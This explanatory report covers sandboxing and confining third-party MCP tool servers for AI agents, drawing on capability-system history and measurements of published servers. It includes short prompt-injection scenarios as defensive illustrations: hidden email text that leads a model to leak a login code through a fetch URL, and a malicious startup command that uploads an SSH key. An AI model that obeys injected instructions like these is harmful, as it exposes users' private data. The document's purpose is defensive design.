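# Confining third-party tool servers used by AI agents

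## Agents, tool servers and the meaning of confinement

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model works through a task by repeatedly choosing an action and reading the result. The model only produces text. To open a file, query a database or send a message, it needs tools, which are functions that other programs carry out for it. A tool server is a program that offers such functions and receives the data the model passes to them. Many agents reach tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that more than 21,000 MCP servers on the public internet were visible to the scanning service Censys by May 2026. That count excludes servers that people download and run on their own machines.

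Anyone can write and publish a tool server. Someone who installs one to convert spreadsheets will give it spreadsheets, often without knowing who wrote it or what else it does. Confinement means running such a program so that it cannot pass the data it receives to anyone except the party that called it. Operating-system researchers defined this problem in 1973, and a commercial system had a working solution in the 1980s.

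### What happens in a tool call

The host is the application that runs the model and connects to tool servers. Before any tool call, the host requests a list of tools from each server. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specification, each entry on the list has a name, usually a description in ordinary language, and a schema of the arguments the tool accepts. The host merges the lists from all its servers and gives the result to the model.

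Suppose a user asks whether to take an umbrella in New York. The model writes a structured request that names the tool `get_weather` and gives "New York" as the location. Writing the request does not run the tool. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the arrangement as a contract in which the application defines which operations exist, the model chooses when to request one, and other code carries it out. The host intercepts the request, finds the server that offers the tool, and sends it the tool's name and the arguments. The server runs its code, which may contact a weather service, and returns a line of text with the temperature and conditions. The host adds that line to the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output. The model then answers the user or writes another request.

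User data leaves the host in the arguments of tool calls, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is designed to let servers see little else. Its *Architecture* (2026) states that the full conversation stays with the host and that a server should not be able to read it or see into other servers. But the model fills in the arguments, and it can include more than the task needs. Some tools need a lot of data anyway. For example, a tool that summarises a contract has to read it. The specification recommends that hosts show users the arguments before sending them, to guard against malicious or accidental leaks. This does not show users what the server does with the data afterwards.

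The text a tool server sends to the agent carries a different risk. Prompt injection is text in content the model reads that makes it act on someone else's instructions. A tool's result enters the same context as the user's request, so a weather report could include a sentence telling the model to look up the user's calendar and pass it to another tool. A tool's description can also contain such instructions, which the model reads before calling the tool. Padilla traces several classes of MCP vulnerability to agents reading descriptions and retrieved content as trusted context before they write the arguments for their calls.

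Where a server runs greatly affects what a user can control. Under the Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) specification, the host launches the server as a subprocess, writes messages to its standard input and reads replies from its standard output. A server reached over HTTP, as in the protocol's *Streamable HTTP*, is an independent process that can serve many clients and receives each message as a web request. In the protocol documentation's examples, Claude Desktop starts a file-access server on the user's own computer, while the server of the software company Sentry runs on Sentry's platform. The messages mean the same thing either way, but with a local server, the user or the host starts the program and can decide what it starts with.

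A local server runs under the user's identity, as Padilla points out, and inherits the user's files and process environment, so running a server locally does not confine it. The server exchanges messages with the host over the standard streams, but these do not limit what else it can do, such as opening its own network connection. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* includes a sample malicious startup command that installs a package and then uploads the user's private SSH key, a credential for logging in to other machines, to an outside website. The same guidance advises hosts to launch local servers in a sandbox with restricted access to files and the network, but does not require it.

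### Lampson's problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer program that wants to use a service program owned by someone else. The service may be proprietary, so the customer cannot read its code. Even if ordinary access control works perfectly and the service sees only the data the customer chose to give it, the service can still do harm in two ways. It may compute the wrong answer, which at least leaves the customer with evidence. It may also leak the customer's input to its owner, generally without leaving any sign. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

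On this account, confinement is a constraint on a particular run of a program, so the same program can run unconfined on one machine and confined on another. Lampson required that no program be able to leak once confined, though a program that tries to escape may fail to work under the constraint. The customer therefore does not need to judge whether each author is honest, which would be hard to do for thousands of authors.

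Lampson then listed ways a service can leak data. A service with memory can collect data and return it when its owner next calls. It can write to a permanent file in the owner's directory, or to a temporary file that the owner reads before it is deleted. It can send a message to a process the owner controls. It can encode data in the bill for its services, or in the pattern of locks on files it can only read. It can also vary its load on the machine, which another program can detect from changes in speed. For a tool server, sending a message is the obvious route, because one web request to its author's site can transmit everything the model put in the arguments.

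Lampson's simplest sufficient rule was total isolation, under which a confined program keeps nothing from one call to the next and calls no other program. He thought this impractical, because even routine requests to the operating system count as calls, so he relaxed it to allow calls to another program if the customer trusts that program or if it is confined too. The relaxed rule fits tool servers closely. A server that forwards its arguments to a translation or logging service is no more confined than that service.

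### The KeyKOS factory

KeyKOS was an operating system for commercial computing services, in use from 1983. It controlled access through capabilities, which it called keys. A key was an unforgeable reference that both named a resource and granted the right to use it. A program could affect something only by holding a key to it, and programs shared nothing unless someone had arranged it. The system stored keys apart from ordinary data, so no program could make a key by writing the right bytes, and anyone inspecting a program knew where to find all its keys.

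*Security in KeyKOS*, by Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues, describes a version of Lampson's confinement problem in which both parties have something to protect. One owns an algorithm and will let others use it but not copy it. The other owns data and wants the algorithm to process it without keeping a copy. The paper's solution is the factory, an object that creates new instances of a program.

The author first builds a factory and installs the code in it, along with any keys the program will need. Each instance the factory produces is sealed, which means nobody can change it without the consent of both the factory's owner and the instance's owner. The user can therefore run the algorithm without seeing it, and the author cannot quietly alter the copy that handles the user's data.

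Next the author gives the user a key to the factory. Before handing over any data, the user passes that key to a factory of their own, which checks the author's factory for holes. A hole is a key to any object outside the compartment in which the instance will run, unless the key is of a restricted, read-only type. A key of this type gives only read-only access to whatever can be reached through it, so a program can use one to consult a reference table but not to write the user's data anywhere. Rajunas and colleagues give the example of a factory that contains a key to its author's space bank, the object that allocates storage. Its instances could copy the user's data into storage that the author owns. The user's factory finds this key and does not certify the author's factory.

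If the factory passes, the user has it build an instance out of storage from the user's own space bank, receives a key to the instance and calls it with the data. Unlike Lampson's confined programs, which had to be memoryless, a KeyKOS instance could keep data between calls, because the data stayed in the user's storage and the instance had no connection through which to send it to anyone else.

The check can establish only whether the keys in the factory are of harmless kinds. It does not analyse the algorithm, so it cannot show that the results will be right. It cannot show that a hole is safe either, so a user who permits one has to trust the code on the other side. The scheme also depends on the correctness of the underlying system, which had about 25,000 lines of code in the kernel and about as many in supporting programs.

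In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro argue that capability systems can confine programs. Passing a capability requires an existing connection between giver and receiver, so a group of objects with no link to the outside cannot create one from within. Some researchers had held for years that such systems could not confine anything, since a program that holds a capability can pass it on. Miller, Yee and Shapiro cite Paul Karger as a source of that claim, but they also quote his 1988 observation that KeyKOS did achieve confinement with its factories.

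Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* compares the factory to a pocket calculator from a manufacturer the buyer does not trust. The buyer can enter private figures because no wires come out of the box. The comparison holds only if the customer starts the program and supplies everything except the manufacturer's code. If the manufacturer offers the calculations through a website instead, the customer cannot tell what connections the service already has. The same is true of a tool server that someone else hosts. Its operator may have confined it well, but the user has to trust the operator about this.

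### A test for tool servers

The same reasoning gives a test for a tool server. Can the host start a fresh instance with no network, no storage that outlives the call and no callback authority, and does the tool still work there?

A fresh instance has no earlier connections and no data from earlier users. Without a network, it cannot send the message Lampson described. The storage condition covers files, caches and databases, any of which could hold the arguments until a later run with fewer restrictions sends them out. Callback authority is any way for the server to later reach, or get a request to, the host, the user, the model or its own author. MCP itself provides some, such as a reply that asks the user for more information before the call can finish.

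The storage condition is stricter than the KeyKOS rule. KeyKOS could let an instance keep its memory because it controlled every connection the instance would ever have. An ordinary computer doesn't guarantee that control over a file left on disk, so an updated version of the same server could read the file a week later with network access. Deleting everything after the call is cruder but easier to verify.

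Recent changes to MCP make fresh instances more practical. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced a revision in July 2026 that removed sessions from the protocol, so that every request carries what the server needs to interpret it. If a local server crashes, the host can start a new process and send the request again. Servers can still keep state between calls, however. The specification suggests that a server with a shopping-basket tool return an identifier for the basket, store the contents under that identifier and look them up on later calls. In its example, baskets expire after 24 hours of inactivity. Such a tool fails the test, but it could pass if it returned the whole basket to the host each time and took it back as an argument.

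Confinement was also easier in KeyKOS because programs started with no powers except their keys, and a checker could read the list of keys. Common operating systems instead start a program with the user's powers. Miller and Shapiro's example is a solitaire game, which needs only a window, some input and perhaps one file for saved games, but can read the user's email and sell it. Confining a tool server on such a system means removing the powers it shouldn't have and checking that none of them remain.

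The test concerns authority, meaning anything a program can do to the world outside itself. Miller and Shapiro distinguish this from permission, which covers only what a program may do directly. A server with no permission to use the network still has the authority to send data out if it can get a program with network access to send it.

A confined program may still leak information through covert channels, which are effects that nobody designed for communication, such as the time a task takes or the load it puts on a machine. Lampson argued that, with suitable coding, a program could send a message through any such channel, however faint the effect, though perhaps very slowly. Rajunas and colleagues accepted that KeyKOS had some covert channels. One program might learn from a short delay whether another had recently used a shared page of memory, although other activity on the machine would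 tend to obscure the signal. Miller and Shapiro exclude covert channels from their definition of confinement, and the test for tool servers does too. This is acceptable for most uses, because a timing signal needs a receiver placed to observe the machine, while a web request can reach the tool server's author from anywhere.

### Whom the test guards against

The most obvious threat is a malicious author who puts code in the server to steal the data it receives. MCP's security guidance lists a harmful payload inside the server among the attacks on local servers. If the server passes the test, the payload may still run and corrupt the tool's answer, but it cannot send the data anywhere.

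A careless author is probably a more common problem. Developers often add code that reports usage or errors because they like to know how people use their software. In an endorsement that MCP's maintainers published with the July 2026 revision, Paul D'Ambra, a product engineer, welcomed the change partly because it makes analytics easier to add to his customers' MCP servers. The analytics show how people use the tools and which missing tools they would have wanted. Such reports may contain only counts, or they may also contain the arguments passed to the tool, which are more useful to a developer because they record what users were trying to do. The tool looks the same to the user in either case, but confinement stops both kinds of report, so the user does not have to find out which kind the author chose.

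A server with no malicious code can also leak data if an attacker misuses it through the model. Suppose an agent can read email and fetch web pages, and an attacker sends the user a message with hidden text. The text tells the model to find a login code in the mailbox and then fetch a web address that ends in that code. If the model complies, the fetch server works as designed and requests the address, which puts the code in the logs of the attacker's website. Cutting off the server's network access would stop the attack, but it would also stop the tool from fetching anything. A unit converter doesn't need network access, so it can be cut off without losing any function, and then no injected instruction can make it send data over the network.

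Even the confined converter could return a result containing an injected instruction. If the agent also has access to private data and a tool that communicates with the outside, the model may follow the instruction and write the data into that tool's arguments. The converter's lack of network access doesn't prevent this, because the host delivers the data to another server that has network access.

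## List every authority a tool server holds

A tool server comes with no list of its powers, unlike a KeyKOS program, which has its keys. The server's tool descriptions describe what the tools are for, but not what the running program can access. Anyone who wants to confine a server must first make a list with seven entries: call arguments, environment variables and credentials, files, the network, subprocesses, storage that survives the call, and callbacks.

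When a local server starts, the host supplies the arguments, the environment and the callbacks. The operating system supplies the other four to any program the user runs, whether or not it needs them.

### Arguments, environment variables and credentials

The host sends the arguments, so it is the last party that can shorten or refuse them. Each request also gives the server data the model did not write. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires every request to include the protocol version and the callbacks the host supports, and recommends that the host identify itself. A request may also carry trace data, which operators use to follow one operation through several systems.

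Environment variables are named values that a program receives when it starts. Developers often use them to store API keys, the secret strings that identify a customer to an online service. How many variables a tool server gets depends on the library the host's developer used, so the same server could receive a cloud password from one host and not from another. With Model Context Protocol's official C# library, the server inherits all the host's variables by default, including credentials, unless the developer switches this off. The protocol's Python library passes on only a short list that its developers consider safe, plus any variables the configuration adds. Glama's *Codebase MCP*, which contains a copy of the TypeScript library's code, has a similar list for Unix systems that covers the user's name, home folder, shell, terminal type and the folders to search for programs.

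Some servers need a credential to do their job. MCP's authorization rules do not apply to local servers that use the standard streams. According to Zuplo's glossary of MCP terms, these servers should take credentials from the environment instead. The user puts a key in the server's configuration, and the host passes it to the server. If the server leaks the key, whoever receives it can use it from another machine, even after the user uninstalls the server. To prevent this, the user has to cancel the key with the service that issued it.

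### Files, network, subprocesses and storage

The Python library's source code shows that it launches a local server by running the configured command with an environment and a working folder, without sandboxing the process. The server can then read the user's SSH keys and the configuration files of other tool servers, which may also contain keys. Passing only a short list of environment variables does not prevent this, since one of them gives the location of the home folder. The working folder doesn't limit what the server can open.

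A server with network access can connect to the public internet, other machines on a company network, and programs on the user's own computer, so two local servers could exchange data without the host seeing it. A server can also listen for incoming connections. Model Context Protocol's security guidance describes how a malicious web page can attack a listening local server through the user's browser by DNS rebinding, which makes a website's name point to the user's own machine.

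A subprocess is another program that the server starts. It normally runs with the same powers as the server, so a server that has no networking code can still send data by starting a program that does. A subprocess may also keep running after the server has answered. When the Python library shuts a server down, it tries to end the server's subprocesses too, but according to comments in its code, one may survive. A surviving subprocess can hold the arguments in memory without writing any file.

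A tool server can keep data between calls in any folder the user can write to, including caches and application settings. It can also keep data in the host's conversation, because anything in a tool's result is added there and may be passed back later as an argument. Denying the server write access to the disk does not prevent this.

### Callbacks

Under the Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) specification, a server that needs more input from the host, the user or the model ends the current call with a reply marked `input_required`. The reply can include requests for a model completion, information from the user, or the user's folders. The host gathers the answers and resends the original call with them attached. It can also decline, and the server must not assume that the host will retry.

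**Sampling** lets a server send a prompt to a model through the host and receive the model's text. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026) specification, the host controls which model answers and the server needs no API key. The host should let the user edit or refuse the prompt and review the response before the server gets it. The server may define tools for the model to use while answering, but the server runs those tools itself, so sampling doesn't give it access to tools on other servers.

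One sampling option lets a server ask the host to add context from all connected servers to the prompt. The server could then get much more data by asking the model to repeat that context. The default is to add nothing, and the host may ignore such a request without telling the server. MCP's maintainers have deprecated the option, so it still works but they plan to remove it.

**Elicitation** lets a server request information from the user. The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) specification defines two modes. In form mode, the host shows a form with simple fields and returns what the user enters. The host must identify the server making the request and let the user review the answers or decline. Servers must not use forms to request passwords or API keys. For those, they must use URL mode, which gives the user a web address to open in a browser. What the user types there goes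 directly to the website and stays out of the host and the model's context.

URL mode also gives a server without network access a way to send data out. The server can write part of a confidential document into the address, and if the user opens it, the browser delivers the text to the server author's website. The specification forbids servers to put sensitive information about the user in the address, but a malicious author can ignore that. More usefully, the specification requires the host to display the destination's domain, get the user's consent, and not fetch the address in advance, which would send the data before the user had decided. A careless user might still agree, so it is safer for the host to declare support for form mode only, reject any URL request that arrives anyway, and show text in forms without clickable links.

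**Roots** are folders that the host tells the server are relevant, such as the user's open project. The Model Context Protocol's *Roots* (2026) specification calls them informational guidance, and the protocol does not make servers stay inside them. *Provide roots*, the protocol's guide to the TypeScript library, adds that the server still accesses the file system with its own permissions. Unlike a KeyKOS key, a root names a resource without granting any right to it. Withholding roots hides the names of some folders, but the server can still open them.

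**Server-supplied interfaces** come from MCP Apps, an optional extension that lets a server provide a web page, such as a chart or a settings form, for the host to display inside the conversation. *MCP 2026-07-28*, an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, says the host shows the page in a sandboxed frame that has no access to the host's own page or cookies (Jaiswal, 2026). The page sends messages to the host, which can relay them to the server. According to the release candidate announcement, tools declare these pages ahead of time so that the host can review them, and actions started from a page go through the same consent steps as ordinary tool calls (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

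The page runs in the user's browser or desktop application, so cutting off the server's network access does not cut off the page's. An ordinary web page can send data out by loading an image from an address that contains the data. A host that displays pages from a confined server therefore also has to block them from loading remote content. The page may also persuade the user to type in something private. Akamai, a web security company, warns that such interfaces could enable phishing because users trust the application they appear in.

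### What the July 2026 revision changed

Before the Model Context Protocol's revision of 28 July 2026, a host and a server began with a handshake to exchange protocol versions and lists of supported features. The server could then send its own requests to the host over the open connection. The revision removed the handshake and sessions. The rules for local servers now allow a server to send only responses and notifications. It can ask for input only in reply to a tool call or a request for a prompt template or resource, so it can no longer prompt the user when nothing is in progress.

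With every request, the host now declares which callbacks it supports, and a server must not ask for any others. This gives the host finer control. For example, it could support forms when it calls a booking tool and declare no callbacks when it calls a unit converter on the same server.

The revision also deprecated sampling, roots and logging (which lets servers send log messages to the host). According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026), the earliest they can be removed is in the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027. Until then hosts can still offer them, and the Python library still implements all three, with warnings, according to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features* page for that library. Elicitation is not listed as deprecated.

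Without a handshake, the first message to a new process can be the tool call itself, which makes it easier to run a fresh instance for each call. Even a call that stops to ask the user something can use two processes. The first saves its unfinished work in a string called `requestState`, and the host passes that string to the second when it retries the call. The host must not use the string for any other request, so the string does not carry data between tasks.

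The gain is modest for local servers, because a host could always start a new process for each call and repeat the handshake, which took some time. Many hosts may still do so, since Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28* notes that the TypeScript library's client performs the older handshake by default.

Some features still need a key, stored data or a running process to last between calls. If `requestState` affects what a user may access, the server must protect it against tampering, usually with a secret key. A new process doesn't have the previous one's key, so the host would have to supply it. The specification doesn't require this protection if tampering could at worst make a request fail. Another optional extension, Tasks, lets a server answer a call with an identifier and finish the work later, which requires a running process or stored data. The host can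 avoid this requirement by not advertising the extension.

**Model access.** The deprecation of sampling makes servers that use a model harder to confine. The recommended replacement is for the server to call a model provider's API directly. With sampling, a server that summarises contracts can run without a network, and the host chooses the model and sends the prompt after the user has had a chance to read it. With direct calls, the server needs a network connection and an API key, and the host no longer sees the prompts. Even if the connection is limited to the provider's address, the server's author could include a key to their own account and collect the contracts there.

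Jaiswal explains that sampling made servers depend on the host's model, which complicated trust boundaries and made servers harder to reason about. That is a fair objection, but a network connection is the larger risk for an untrusted server. Often the server needs neither. It could extract the text and return it to the host, whose model can then write the summary.

The replacements for logging differ in a similar way. A local server can write its messages to standard error, an output stream that the host may capture, forward or ignore. The alternative, OpenTelemetry, is a standard for collecting logs and performance data, usually by sending them to a separate collector. Standard error suits a confined server better because it needs no connection. The host should still treat the messages as user data because they may contain the arguments, which would leave the host if it forwarded the messages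 to an outside logging service.

### Who can enforce each limit

Rules in the specification about what servers must not do help honest developers avoid mistakes, but they don't protect against malicious ones. The host can enforce limits on anything that passes through it, and the operating system can enforce limits on what the server process does by itself.

In *Where Does MCP Security End?*, Krakauer and Schaad (2026) judge how far to trust a control by asking whether a unit test, a small automated check, can prove that it works, and whether anyone can get around it without exploiting a bug. When they applied this framework to a company's file-transfer server, the testable controls worked as predicted, but controls that depended on how a model interprets text failed.

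Krakauer and Schaad wrote for server developers and did not evaluate hosts, but their questions are useful for hosts too. A program inside a sandbox can test a network block by trying to connect, and can get around it only through a flaw in the sandbox. The program has no such test for an instruction telling the model to keep private data out of arguments, and that instruction can be bypassed without a sandbox flaw.

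| Authority | Who grants it by default | What the protocol does about it | Who can withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call arguments | Host, as the model wrote them | Recommends showing them to the user | Host |
| Environment variables and credentials | Host; the amount depends on its library | Leaves the choice to the host | Host |
| Files | Operating system | Roots name folders but do not limit access | Operating system, if the host starts the server in a sandbox |
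| Network | Operating system | Recommends restricting it | Operating system, in the same way |
| Subprocesses | Operating system | Sets out how the host ends the server, with no limit on what the server starts | Operating system, in the same way |
| Storage that survives the call | Operating system | Lets servers keep state if they choose | Operating system, by blocking writes; host, by deleting what remains |
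| Callbacks | Host, by declaring support | Forbids requests the host has not declared | Host, by declaring none and refusing any that arrive |

The host has to request restrictions on the four operating-system powers when it starts the server. MCP's security guidance requires only a weaker measure. A host that offers one-click installation of local servers must show the user the exact start command in full, warn that it may be dangerous, and wait for approval. The user can then spot a command that openly uploads a private key, but can learn little from one that starts a package by name, because the package's code determines what happens next.

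The sandbox the guidance recommends would limit that code. The guidance also advises hosts to let the user grant access to a particular folder or the network when the server needs it. Starting the server with no access also makes the inventory more reliable, because if someone forgets to list a power the server needs, the tool fails and the user notices. A server that starts with full access keeps any power left off the list, and nobody notices.

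### Example: a file-conversion server

Suppose a user installs a local server whose only tool converts Word documents to PDF by running LibreOffice. The host uses the C# library with its default settings and supports every callback.

The tool takes the path of a document as its argument, because a model can't practically write out a whole Word file. A path is only a name, so the server also needs permission to read the file. The host can copy the document into an empty temporary folder, give the server access to that folder, and change the path to match. This is better than granting access to the user's documents folder, which would expose every other document in it.

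| Authority | Powers held | Powers needed | Powers to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call arguments | Whatever the model writes | The document's path and the output format | Any other fields; the original path, which may reveal names of people or projects |
| Environment variables and credentials | All the host's variables, including API keys | The program search path and a home folder | Everything else; point the home folder to the temporary folder |
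| Files | Everything the user can read or write | The document, the temporary folder, and read-only access to LibreOffice and fonts | The rest of the disk |
| Network | Any address the computer can reach, and listening for connections | None | All of it, including connections to other programs on the computer |
| Subprocesses | Any program the user can run | LibreOffice | Other programs where practical; any process still running after the call |
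| Storage that survives the call | Any folder the user can write to | None | All of it; the host collects the PDF and deletes the temporary folder |
| Callbacks | Sampling, elicitation, roots and interfaces | None | All of them; a choice such as page size can be an argument |

LibreOffice stores settings in the user's home folder, so a server with no writable home folder might fail to convert anything. Using the temporary folder as the home folder solves this, and the host deletes the settings along with everything else in it.

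Removing network access can change the output in one case, when a Word document links to an image on a website instead of containing it. The PDF will then lack that image. Letting the server fetch it would mean allowing connections to addresses the document's author chose, and the author could learn from the request alone that someone had opened the document. A user who needs the image can embed it before converting the document.

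## Sort tools by the outside access they need

The file converter in the last example had full internet access but didn't need it, whereas a web browser would be useless without it. Before choosing a sandbox, whoever confines a set of tools has to know which ones can work without network access. Three classes are enough for this. A closed tool can do its job without an outward channel, which is any path by which data can reach a party outside the user's control. A fixed-destination tool needs to reach one known service. An open-destination tool needs to reach addresses chosen at the time of the call.

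### The sorting procedure

To sort a tool, you can first describe its job in one sentence from the user's side, such as "turn this Word document into a PDF". You can then ask whether the tool could do that job on a computer with no network connection, assuming the program is already installed and the host supplies the input. If it could, the tool is closed.

If the answer is no, the next question is whether the user could say, before the call, who will receive the data. If so, the tool is fixed-destination. If the recipient depends on the arguments the model writes, or on something the tool reads during the call, the tool is open-destination.

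A tool can send data beyond the machine it connects to. An email tool usually connects to a single mail server, so all its traffic through the firewall goes to one fixed address. The mail server then forwards the message to any recipient the model specifies. Email therefore belongs in the open class.

If the host knows in advance which address a tool needs, it can block connections to all others. In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) took a malicious Google Maps server from a public collection and ran it in their sandbox, AgentBox. While running, the server's code replaced Google's address with another one, but AgentBox allowed connections only to Google's address, so the attack failed. A general web-fetch tool cannot have such a rule because it routinely needs to reach unfamiliar addresses. But a user who needs it only to read one software library's documentation can limit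 it to that site for that job.

| Tool | Works with the cable out? | Recipient known before the call? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Yes | Not needed | Closed |
| Document converter | Yes | Not needed | Closed |
| Code runner | Yes, if the code works on supplied data | Not needed | Closed |
| Local file search | Yes | Not needed | Closed |
| Database query | Only if the database is on the same computer | Yes, the database's operator | Closed or fixed-destination |
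| Issue tracker | No | Yes, if the project is private | Fixed-destination |
| Web search | No | Yes, the search provider | Fixed-destination |
| Web fetch | No | No | Open-destination |
| Email | No | No | Open-destination |
| Browser | No | No | Open-destination |

Some of these entries depend on how the user configures the tool. Anyone can read an issue filed in a public software project, so an issue tracker that can write to public projects has no fixed set of recipients, even though it contacts only one company. A database tool may also be able to send data beyond the database it connects to. The official server for Snowflake, a cloud data warehouse, has a tool that accepts any SQL query, according to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025). Some database systems have SQL commands that export a table to an outside address. If a query tool's database account has permission to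 run those commands, it is an open-destination tool, and the remedy is an account without that permission.

Although the procedure sorts individual tools, a sandbox confines a whole server. If a server offers one tool that converts documents and another that emails them, the conversion code can also use the network connection opened for email. The host can avoid this by running two copies of the server, one without network access for conversions and one with network access for email. The email copy then receives only the documents that the user wants to send.

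### Reading tools also send data

A tool that only looks things up can still leak data, because every lookup sends a request. If a manager asks an agent about redundancy law and the model searches for the name of the employee concerned, the search provider learns the name. With web fetch, the data can be in the address itself, as in the earlier attack that put a login code in a website's logs. Even a short address has room for a password. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a web-research server through which an attacker could collect users' queries.

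MCP has a label called `readOnlyHint` for tools that do not modify their environment. A developer can honestly apply it to a fetch tool, since requesting a page usually changes nothing on the site. In a post on these labels, Model Context Protocol (2026) suggests that a host might automatically approve read-only tools from a trusted server. That is reasonable for a tool that reads local files, but with a fetch tool, the user loses the chance to see the address before the request goes out.

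Many hosts don't ask for approval before running a tool. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications that connect to MCP servers and found that 37.2% do. In most of the others, the model can call any enabled tool unconditionally. Logging is much more common, at 90.8%, but a log shows the user a query only after it has been sent.

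Another MCP label, `openWorldHint`, comes closer to the sorting above. It marks whether a tool deals with an open world of external entities or with a closed domain. The documentation for MCP's C# library gives web search as an example of an open world and access to a memory store as an example of a closed domain. Web search counts as open there partly because strangers wrote the text it returns, which may contain prompt injection, but the query goes to one company that the user can name in advance. The label cannot express this difference because it uses a single open-or-closed value for both the data a tool sends and the data it receives. Its meaning also varies with the setting, since "external" can mean outside the user's machine or outside a company's network.

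Tool authors apply these labels themselves, and many leave them out. An unlabelled tool counts as open. During the review of the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a host could use a label it cannot trust. If the label declares a tool closed, the host doesn't need to trust it, because it can enforce the label by running the tool in a sandbox without network access. The tool will work if the label is true. If the label is false, the tool may fail, but it cannot send the data over the network, so the author gains nothing by lying. Model Context Protocol also recommends network controls or sandboxing to anyone who needs a guarantee.

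### Separate what the job requires from what suits the vendor

Some tools fail without a network connection for reasons that have little to do with their job. You can identify these tools by asking what the user would lose if the program kept running without the connection.

The host should block a tool's usage statistics and treat the tool as closed, because the user loses nothing when the statistics aren't sent. A well-written program ignores the failure to send them. If the program crashes instead, it has a bug that its author should fix.

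Licence checks are more awkward, because the program may not run without one. The check needs only a licence number, but a program that can read a confidential contract when it makes the check could send the contract as well. A vendor can avoid the problem by issuing a digitally signed licence file, which the program verifies offline. If the vendor requires an online check but the program can save the result, the host can run the check in an instance that has no user data and copy the result into the confined instance. If the program must contact the vendor during every job, the user cannot run it as a closed tool and has to trust the vendor with the documents or find another program.

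A converter that downloads fonts has a better reason to connect, since a missing font can change line breaks and page numbers. But the user can install a large set of fonts before giving the converter any documents. AgentBox similarly downloads a server's package from a public registry before blocking all traffic except to the permitted addresses. Downloading fonts on demand is worse for privacy even if the converter isn't malicious, because the supplier can infer something about the document from a request for a Khmer font.

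The same approach works for dictionaries, tax tables and other material that changes slowly. It can also help with data that changes daily. For example, a currency converter can download the full table of exchange rates each morning, before it receives any amounts, and then do the conversions offline. The approach fails only when the request itself has to contain the user's data, as when a tool looks up one customer's credit record.

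A translator that calls a paid service is the hardest of these cases. Translation programs can run on an ordinary computer, so the job does not require a connection. The vendor may prefer a remote service because it makes charging easier or keeps the translation model secret, but the remote model may also produce better translations and be too large for the user's machine. As written, the tool has a fixed destination and would break without network access, so the user must choose between it and a local replacement. For a restaurant menu, the better translation is probably worth sending the text away. For an unannounced merger agreement, a rougher local translation may be enough to decide which pages need a human translator. It is therefore useful to record both the tool's class as written and whether a closed substitute exists.

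Bühler and colleagues sent automatically generated permission lists to the maintainers of 96 MCP servers. Some maintainers suggested that the lists separate required from optional access, so that users could apply a stricter sandbox. Maintainers are well placed to make this distinction, because someone who reads only the code can see that a program opens a connection but may not be able to tell whether the program's results depend on it.

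### Treat storage in the same way

The storage equivalent of pulling out the cable is deleting everything the tool wrote as soon as the call ends. A calculator or converter will work just as well on the next call, but a notes tool won't, because its job is to keep text between calls. A notes tool therefore fails the earlier test for confinement, even if its author is honest.

A server that fails that test can still keep the notes where its author can't read them. The host can give the server one folder that belongs to the user and block the server's network access, much as a KeyKOS instance kept its data in the user's own storage. The network block has to cover every program that can open the folder, including later versions of the server. The user also needs to be able to read, back up and delete the folder without the author's help.

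The host can instead send a small set of notes with each call, like the shopping basket described earlier, so that the server needs no lasting storage. This becomes impractical once the notes run to thousands of pages, because the host has to send all of them even when the user wants one line.

Other tools keep data only for speed or for the author's benefit. A local file search may build an index to avoid rereading every document. The index can contain much of the documents' text, so it should have the same protection as the documents. The tool can rebuild the index for each call if the user has a few hundred files, but that could take too long for a large archive. In that case, the index should go in a folder with the same restriction as the notes. If a tool keeps a history of past searches but never uses it to answer new ones, the host can delete the history because it doesn't help the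 user.

Some memory tools keep their data on the tool author's servers, perhaps so that users can reach it from several devices. Such a tool connects to a fixed destination, but its author holds everything the user has stored. MCP's example of memory access as a closed domain does not distinguish between data held on those servers and a file on the user's disk. A user who wants notes on two devices can instead keep the folder local and use a separate program they trust to synchronise it, so the notes tool needs no network access.

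### What kinds of tools people publish and install

Published counts of MCP tools don't use these three categories, so they give only a rough idea of how many tools could be closed. The most useful figures on access come from Bühler and colleagues, who had language models draft lists of the permissions needed by 296 of the most popular MCP servers on GitHub. By this count, 83.1% of the servers make outgoing network connections, 74.1% read files and 49.3% write them. Two of the researchers also wrote lists by hand for 48 of the servers, and these agreed with the automatic lists on 96.5% of entries.

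About one popular server in six therefore makes no outgoing connections. The share of tools that could work without them is probably higher, because a single tool that makes them puts its whole server in the 83.1%, and the method doesn't separately count connections made for the vendor's benefit.

Li and colleagues got a lower figure for network use. They scanned 2,562 servers for known function names and found network functions in 1,438 of them, or 56%, and file functions in 613. Their scanner skipped third-party libraries, so it could miss a server that reaches an online service through one. They also drew on a general marketplace, while Bühler and colleagues chose servers by popularity. Both studies still found network use in more than half of servers. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, cites an analysis by the software company Docker in which 33% of tools allowed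 unrestricted network access. That figure measures what the tools can reach, which may be far more than they need.

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) assembled a smaller set of ten real servers for security tests in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*. Two, for local files and local code history, would normally be closed. Seven connect to named services, such as Wikipedia, the note-taking service Notion and Alibaba's cloud, and the tenth handles email. The researchers wanted tools with sensitive privileges, so the set probably contains fewer closed tools than a random sample would.

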